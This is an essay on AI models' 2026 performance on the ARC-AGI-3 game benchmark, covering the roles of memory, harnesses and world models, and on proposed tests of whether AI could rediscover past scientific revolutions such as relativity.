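At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize told each model that it was playing a game and should win, gave it no tools, and carried the model's replies forward from one turn to the next.

The software around a model, often called a harness, made a large difference on some games. A harness designed by researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could evidently read the grid and use the controls, so something else caused its failure on the second game. ARC Prize also took the contrast as a reason to keep specially designed harnesses off its official leaderboard, since they might contain their designers' understanding of the games.

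On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the private games. The analysts wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, a machine made a correct observation but had a false model of the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container to the right angle and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern in the corner of the screen. Opus 4.7 had recorded by its fourth step that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours or dips the paint. But it never connected these actions with the target, and it scored 0%.

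GPT-5.5 failed at the same game in another way, which the analysts also found repeatedly. It treated the paint as sand or as part of Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle. The models also mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. Like the Soviet warning system, they fitted what they observed to a category they already had.

The models could also complete a level without learning how the game worked. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. A tester therefore has good reason to change the situation after a success, or to ask the system what will happen next, before concluding that the system has the right model.

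Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one and then moved on to others. Rudolph's trainee anaesthetists had made the same two mistakes. The comparison between the two models is a little uneven. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard tests, so the analysts used a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

### Giving the model its memory back

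Scores began to rise in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the private games on 9 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July and completed five public games that no model had beaten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated some of the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better logical reasoning.

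Five days later, OpenAI offered a different explanation for its own model's poor result. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but it had to interpret the game afresh each turn.

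The set-up also lost the moves themselves, because it deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only about 40 pictures. A player on a level that takes a few hundred moves would have lost most of the early evidence.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other replaced deletion with compaction, which means summarising a long record and continuing from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In the game OpenAI chose as a demonstration, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but Sol completed all six levels with its memory retained.

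This doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 failed at the paint game for lack of memory, because Sol was a newer model from another company. But a player who starts afresh every turn would probably have trouble combining a discovery from step four with one from step six.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the headline comparison was unfair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the easier public games. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted that companies might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

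Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much higher scores from the same models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Like OPINE-World, their system has the model write a game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. It scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and almost 99% with two Claude models. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, whereas the human baseline comes from people's first attempts. Still, Sol could do far better on these games than its 13.3% score implied, if it had to state its theory exactly and check it.

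### From September to December

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the private games in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long records. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

Astra did this partly by writing compact symbolic models of the games. It represented their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. When Opus failed at the paint game, by contrast, it had recorded what two keys did but had no general rule to plan from.

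The written rules are useful to anyone who wants to know what model a system is using, because reading them doesn't require a probe. But the higher-scoring set-up also preserves reasoning in a form that ARC Prize calls opaque. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between seeing everything the system carries from one move to the next and seeing its best performance.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different set-ups, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like increase over eight weeks was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable.

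ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved, the first model to do so, and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. The table lists the scores that can be compared.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
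| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December results | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December results | 70.3% | 100% |

Teams in the foundation's competition had to use limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available model on a single graphics card. The entry tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The winning entry in the separate competition for papers gave a model a complete history of its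 observations and actions and let it search that history with code.

Some models that are very good at related puzzles still do badly here. ARC Prize reports that Inkling 2 Small, a November model, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-1 is an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. Finding a rule in examples that someone has selected is evidently much easier than deciding what to try.

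### How much was lost memory?

Memory was clearly part of the problem. At the same level of reasoning effort, preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9%. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in that set-up even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard set-up. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so keeping a usable record of the game may have mattered more than preserving the reasoning.

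But lost memory can't explain all the early failures. When OpenAI restored GPT-5.6 Sol's memory, the model recovered only 25 of the 87 points it had been missing, and remained below the estimated human average. Scores in the standard set-up also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December, although the set-up still discarded the same private reasoning. Later models must have been better at working out the games, at writing themselves useful notes, or both.

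We can't neatly divide the credit between the model and its memory, because each makes the other more useful. Remembering its first six moves helps a model little unless it draws a general rule from them, and it still needs to remember that rule at move 200. It therefore makes sense to test the model together with the software it will run in, as Chen and colleagues' first step would require, because a score from a different set-up can be too high or too low.

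Training is another possible explanation for the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that developers' models had absorbed much of the foundation's earlier tests. For example, a Gemini model solving a puzzle given only as numbers named the colours those numbers stand for, although nobody had told it the code. A company could have a model generate and practise on thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, which would make the private games less unfamiliar to it. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones, which limits this advantage but can't rule it out.

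### New concepts or familiar ones

A system that starts a game without knowing its rules and ends up predicting every move has built a new model in the sense used here, because it could not have done this by adjusting the numbers in an existing model. The designers built the games from objects, shapes, simple physics and purposes, and made sure that untrained people could solve them, which suggests that the new model requires new combinations of familiar concepts rather than new concepts.

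*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers asked paid volunteers to think aloud as they played the 25 public games. They collected 144 successful playthroughs from 64 people, listed 354 mechanisms in the games, and marked when each mechanism first took effect and when the player first recognised it. They compared these records with 119 successful runs by language models with specially designed software around them.

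The mechanisms look familiar. In the game BP35, for example, a player moves up if gravity points up and the cell above is clear, and clicking on a green support removes it. Reversible gravity is strange, but anyone who has the concepts of gravity and direction can combine them to form the idea.

People sometimes recognised a mechanism before it had taken effect. One person headed for a green square, having correctly guessed that it was the goal. This happened for 4% of the mechanisms whose recognition the researchers could time, and for between 7% and 11% in the language models' runs. Players can make such guesses only if a game resembles something they already know. Mostly, though, players recognised a mechanism only after seeing it work.

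Both groups also used analogies to things outside the game, in 26% of the human playthroughs and 22% of the models'. One person took an object in BP35 for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when nothing happened. A model compared another game to peg solitaire. In May, ARC Prize's analysts had blamed such analogies for many failures, but the analogies were evidently a normal part of success too, and become a problem when a player doesn't give up one that has failed.

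People and models corrected their errors at similar rates. People abandoned 11 of 15 mistaken conclusions about how a game worked, and the models abandoned 451 of 593. The models may have so many more recorded mistakes partly because they write down their beliefs so explicitly. The records cover only players who succeeded, so they can't show how often people get permanently stuck.

About 41% of people's information-seeking actions had no particular hypothesis behind them, compared with about 11% of the models'. In the game LF52, one person admitted not knowing what some purple objects were and started clicking on them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because another 36% of the models' actions mixed several purposes. But exploring without a hypothesis could be valuable in a world that requires a new concept. By Fodor's argument, people can't test a hypothesis they can't yet state,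 but they can still act on an object to see what it does.

People also described mechanisms loosely in half of their playthroughs. For example, they said that an enemy "follows" them without specifying the delay. The models did so in only 14% of theirs, and otherwise tended to use exact rules. One recorded an enemy's patrol as five row numbers and a cycle of eight moves. Exact rules suit small games without randomness, but they would be harder to maintain on a street, where no model can track every detail.

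These results bear on the limit that Kott and Alberts proposed. They refute, at least in small worlds, the assumption that a machine can use only the models it starts with. But they don't show whether a machine can cope when it needs a drastically new model, because the successful systems seem to have assembled theirs from parts they already had. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

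### Worlds that defy expectations

One way to make the test harder is to change rules the machine already knows, so that relying on the usual ones produces wrong predictions. Suppose a system can experiment on a simulated planet where gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. If it relies on Newton's law, it will predict that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but an experiment would show that the force falls to an eighth.

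This is a good test of whether a system follows its data, but a weaker test of whether it can form new concepts, because the altered law still concerns masses, distances and forces, and only the exponent has changed. Asaph Hall made the same kind of change when he adjusted Newton's law to fit Mercury's orbit.

Mars, a 2024 test described by Liu and colleagues, makes broader changes. It alters the terrain, the behaviour of characters and the order in which tasks depend on one another, so that common sense gives wrong answers. AutumnBench, from 2026, adds hidden states and chance. These additions matter because OPINE-World's method relies on games without randomness. AutumnBench also separates free exploration from the tasks that follow. A tester can then test the same model in more than one way, which would help to catch a player that, like Opus in ka59, had won with the wrong model.

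Liu and colleagues suggest going further by delaying a game's effects, so that a player has to gather evidence over many actions before any pattern appears. Alternatively, designers could program only simple local rules and let the important effects arise from combinations of them. The player would then have to invent a description that nobody had written into the game, as an observer of the domino computer has to come up with the idea of a prime number. ARC Prize is aiming its next test, ARC-AGI-4, at what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than just applying known ones. According to Faisal, it plans to launch the test in early 2027.

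## Testing machines against past scientific revolutions

Players can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games with familiar ideas such as walls and gravity. Some scientific theories required new ideas because they changed what scientists thought the world consisted of. General relativity, for example, replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. Since we already know these theories, researchers can test whether a machine finds one when given only what people knew beforehand.

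### A machine with a cut-off date

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a language model on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence, according to Zhang's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature by Philip Ball in *Nature*. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes another version, with a 1901 cut-off and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 as the target.

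The 1911 date makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had his central idea, the equivalence principle, in 1907 and had already published it in a review article. The principle is that within a small region, nobody can tell gravity from acceleration. In a closed lift, 3 metres wide, that a rocket accelerates through empty space at 9.8 metres per second squared, dropped objects would hit the floor just as they do on Earth. A beam of light takes a hundred-millionth of a second to cross the lift, and in that time the acceleration brings the floor about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres closer to the beam. To someone inside, the beam bends downwards by that distance, which is less than the width of a proton. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, gravity must bend light too.

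Einstein published a calculation of this bending in 1911, so a model with Hassabis's cut-off might have been trained on it, if the training text included German journals. The model would still have to find the curved geometry and the final equations. A judge could test for this by checking how much bending the model predicts, because the equivalence principle alone gives only about half the bending of starlight that the finished theory does.

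David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a more detailed procedure, the Einstein Test, in May 2026:

1. Developers submit the design of their system and the way they will train it.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance, and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system learns only from this material.
3. The testers set the system the problem that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the facts that later turned out to matter.
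4. The system can ask for experimental results. The testers supply any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment wasn't feasible then, the system can design another, and the testers have it carried out.
5. The system stops when it offers an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

They leave the time limit, the budget and the number of breakthroughs for others to settle.

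The third step is harder than it looks, and their own example shows why. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed this before 1905. It follows from a formula that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré were already using, which for a clock moving at speed v comes to

t′ = t × √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 60% of that speed, the clock advances 8 hours while clocks at rest advance 10. Poincaré called t′ a "fictitious time", while Einstein held that it was simply the time. A tester who asks for an explanation of time dilation has already told the system that t′ is real.

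The formula also complicates the fifth step. A system could copy Lorentz's equations from its training material and produce a formal equivalent of part of special relativity, while retaining the concepts of an ether and a single true time. To find out whether its concepts have changed, testers would need to ask a question such as whether there is always a fact about which of two distant events happened first. The answer is yes under Lorentz's theory and no under Einstein's.

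### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have trained language models on historical text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis on text published before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum theory and both theories of relativity. According to Zhang, Hla described to the model phenomena that people could observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

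The model mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics that didn't relate the phenomena to one another. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles the modern idea of photons, but it did not develop the idea. Einstein linked the energy of each packet of light to the light's frequency, which explains why brighter light frees more electrons without making them faster. The model may also have been repeating Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which books from before 1900 discuss.

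Machina Mirabilis is tiny by current standards. The documentation for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists 3.29 billion parameters. The model can process 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, which is much less than Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, at about 30 journal pages. According to the documentation, the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, which is why there is a cleaner one. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens, which cover Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity.

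Talkie, a larger model developed by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). General relativity was well known by 1931, so Talkie can't take Hassabis's test, but researchers could ask it to come up with later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines. The results Levine and colleagues published in April concern easier tasks. In one, they showed vintage models a few examples of Python, a programming language from decades after the cut-off, and asked for new programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example.

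Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, yet Talkie's output still reflects some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old books may have modern introductions or wrong dates, and the best modern text-recognition systems sometimes insert modern facts when scanning them. Older scanning software makes so many errors that a model learns only about 30% as efficiently from its text as from human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning. The developers also used current Claude models to help train Talkie to hold a conversation.

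*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks of later text into historical models' training data. It tests which of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 each model can recall, and how surprising descriptions of them are to the model. If the cut-off has worked, descriptions of events after it should be more surprising. This check would catch a model trained on text about the moon landings, but a single footnote on curved space in the training data could invalidate Hassabis's test without affecting the check's results.

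A cheaper approach is to tell a modern model to ignore what happened later. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces one such instruction, which tells the model that its memory ends before a given year. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that these instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears only indirectly on the question. Another option is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's usual terms, although a model could still recognise the underlying idea. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, avoids the problem by having an AI system investigate invented worlds with different laws.

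The failures so far are weak evidence about larger systems, because models this small had almost no chance of succeeding. The early failure to detect the neutrino was weak evidence for a similar reason. A success would be much more informative, unless the answer had leaked into the training data.

Building a larger historical model will only partly help, because the supply of surviving old text is limited. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be years behind the models that now solve ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps developers could make up some of the difference by training historical models to reason through mathematics problems from the period, whose answers a computer can check.

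### Was there anything for the data to show?

An argument might settle the question if the historical models are too weak to do so. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that no language model of the present kind, whatever its size, could have invented general relativity. His argument depends on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. In the cold room example, deduction goes from "the window is open and it is freezing outside" to "the room will cool". Induction goes from many cold evenings with an open window to the rule that open windows cool rooms. Abduction goes from a surprisingly cold room to the hypothesis that someone has left a window open.

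According to Zahavy, many AI researchers see discovery as compression, the search for a short rule that reproduces the data. This is a form of induction, and it needs errors to correct. Newton's theory had almost none when Einstein began, so induction gave him no reason to replace it. Deduction couldn't have produced his starting assumptions either, because it only draws out what assumptions imply. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have used abduction, and thinks he did so by imagining the bodily experience of falling, which language models can't do.

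The claim about errors is only partly right. Newton's theory had one known failure, in Mercury's orbit, and the discrepancy, though tiny, was about twenty times the measurement error. Accounting for it would have helped a program designed to compress the observations. Zahavy's better point is that the program would probably have made a small addition to Newton's theory, as Le Verrier did when he proposed the planet Vulcan.

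The successes of Newton's theory also contained a clue. In it, a body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls it. The theory doesn't require these to be equal, yet by Einstein's time experiments had shown that they agreed to about one part in a billion. Suppose their ratio could have been anything from 0 to 2. A theory that leaves the ratio open gives such close agreement a probability of about one in a billion, while a theory that makes the two masses the same thing gives it a probability of 1. The marginal likelihood, used earlier for Mercury, therefore overwhelmingly favors the second theory.

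A Newtonian could have added the rule that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, as physicists had in effect done, so nobody had to adopt Einstein's theory to fit the data. But the equality was a coincidence worth explaining, and Einstein said that his idea about falling gave this "uncommonly peculiar experimental law" a deep physical meaning. To notice the coincidence, a machine would have to look for unexplained agreements as well as errors.

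Zahavy anticipates the reply that Einstein was compressing theories rather than data, since general relativity unified inertia and gravity. He answers that the theory looks simple only in retrospect, because Einstein went through more complicated theories to reach it. This answer counts against a program that accepts only immediate improvements. It is a weaker objection to compression as the final standard, because many search methods temporarily keep candidates that seem worse.

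### Other routes to a new theory

Zahavy's claim about deduction is true of any single theory, but one theory's assumptions can be deduced from another theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, and treated gravity as a force carried by a particle called the graviton. This shows that the equations can be reached without the lift thought experiment, but not that anyone could have deduced them in 1911, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet and Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for.

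Zahavy gives deduction a large role. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations for general relativity, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. This mistake delayed the theory by two years. Zahavy thinks a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly find such an error and derive the theory. On this view, the model lacks only the ability to come up with those assumptions.

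The least convincing part of the argument is that this step needs a body. Balani and Panda give the counterexample of Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900 while trying to explain how hot objects radiate. Classical physics gives every frequency of radiation the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k a constant. There is no limit to how high the frequency can go, so the total energy is infinite. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy only in packets of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. The average energy then becomes

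hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Planck didn't have to imagine being a hot object to think of energy packets. When a packet's energy is a hundredth of kT, his formula gives 99.5% of the classical value, so the old theory still works at low frequencies. At ten times kT, it gives about 1/2,200 of that value, and the total energy stays finite.

Balani and Panda also say that Planck had no dataset to compress. This is hard to accept, because they acknowledge that he already had a formula that fitted the measurements. His quantum hypothesis explained why that formula worked, so the case shows that abduction doesn't require a body, but it doesn't show that abduction is possible without data.

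Instead of requiring a body, Balani and Panda propose that a system can generate a truly new axiom only if its errors use up physical resources, with larger errors using up more. A language model uses the same amount of computation to produce a wrong word as a right one. But an AI agent that checks its predictions and keeps working until they succeed uses more energy when it is wrong. OPINE-World worked this way, since it had to rewrite its program after every failed prediction. Balani and Panda's criterion therefore doesn't exclude current agents, and they haven't tested whether satisfying it improves a system's hypotheses.

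Zahavy's title also claims more than his argument supports. He accepts that the older ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, but objects that they leave out the physical experience of acting and seeing what happens. The 2026 games let a machine act, and the best systems now solve them all, so machines can make small abductive leaps. We don't yet know whether they can make one as large as Einstein's. Hla's model was given a description of the lift and still failed, but the model was too small for this to be strong evidence either way.

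### Better predictions, fewer theories

Machines might also fail to produce new theories because people mostly build them for other purposes, such as prediction. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI is going through the history of physics backwards. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles without knowing why the cycles worked. Kepler later found formulas for the planets' motion, and Newton and Einstein found principles that explain such formulas. Early AI programs such as BACON searched for formulas, while many recent successes, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, are networks that predict without giving any formula.

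One classification sorts discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI achievements in the first two categories, such as a candidate formula for the concentration of dark matter. The third category lists human achievements such as calculus, with a question mark for AI.

The backward trend depends partly on which examples one chooses. GraphCast contains no new theory of the atmosphere, for example, but its developers built it to forecast the weather. Shalyt and colleagues agree that the trend reflects incentives and isn't a law. More importantly, they argue that a network with no explicit theory can't have a crisis, because its developers can always retrain it when it fails. This is a danger for a system that must recognise when its concepts are no longer adequate, because each retraining improves the fit and removes the evidence that something was wrong.

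Past scientific revolutions also give a reason not to dismiss theories built from existing concepts. James Clerk Maxwell worked out his equations for electricity and magnetism with the help of an imaginary mechanism of spinning vortices. Physicists later discarded the vortices but kept the equations, which became the basis of a new kind of theory, about fields instead of mechanical parts. A machine that starts by recombining familiar concepts could likewise arrive at an unfamiliar one.

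### Proofs and new concepts

Since Zahavy wrote, AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In May 2026 it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Ifanr's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave a three-page proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about half a century. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped a mathematician find a short counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. In September OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

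Some people think these results have little bearing on science. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, written days after the Navier–Stokes result, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, where the rules are fixed or someone has already cleaned the data. BACON rediscovered Kepler's laws, but only from numbers that already fitted them. Collins thinks real science needs a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, Hontas Farmer (2026) also objects to the assumption that physics will be next.

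The Erdős result is a good case for asking whether a machine introduced new concepts. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the orbit-predicting transformer, calls it real conceptual progress, according to Zhang. The AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than just trying huge numbers of possibilities. Mullainathan adds that the AI was combining ideas already in the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein's discovery seemed to come from nowhere.

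That contrast is too sharp, because Einstein also used existing ideas, including a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s and that Grossmann brought to his attention. A better comparison is what happened to the question in each case. The AI invented concepts to settle Erdős's conjecture, which means the same today as it did before the disproof. Einstein's concepts replaced the question "What force holds the Earth in its orbit?", which has no direct answer in general relativity because the Earth follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime.

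By this standard, the Yang–Mills proof also worked within given concepts. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the original theory in 1954, physicists have used its quantum version for decades, and mathematicians had already specified the conditions a proper construction would have to meet. A committee of outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. The proof is still an achievement, because people had failed for half a century to show that the theory made mathematical sense, but it confirms what physicists already believed the world was made of.

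AI's contribution to particle physics earlier in the year was more modest. In February OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had found a simple formula for certain collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, described the pattern as people identifying the problem and the model simplifying and generalising. The problem belonged to a well-studied area. Jakub Krys, a physicist who had spent four years on the same kind of calculation, writes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that he knew more than half of the works cited in the gluon paper. Shalyt and colleagues count formulas of this kind as new laws rather than new frameworks.

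These results undermine the common argument that language models can only repeat what people have written, because nobody had written the disproof of Erdős's conjecture or the missing proofs. The argument that machines can't pose a new question still stands, mainly because mathematicians had posed all these questions in advance.

Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues also suggest a forward-looking version of the Einstein Test, which could address this. Testers would give a system everything people know today and ask for a breakthrough in some area of research. The strongest current models could take part, and the answer couldn't leak because nobody would know it yet. In a small example from microbiology, an AI system given only introductory information proposed a hypothesis about how genes move between bacteria, and the hypothesis matched researchers' unpublished findings. A new theory of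 gravity would be much harder to judge, because testers would have no historical answer to compare it with and might have to wait years for an experiment, as astronomers waited until the eclipse of 1919 to measure the bending of starlight.
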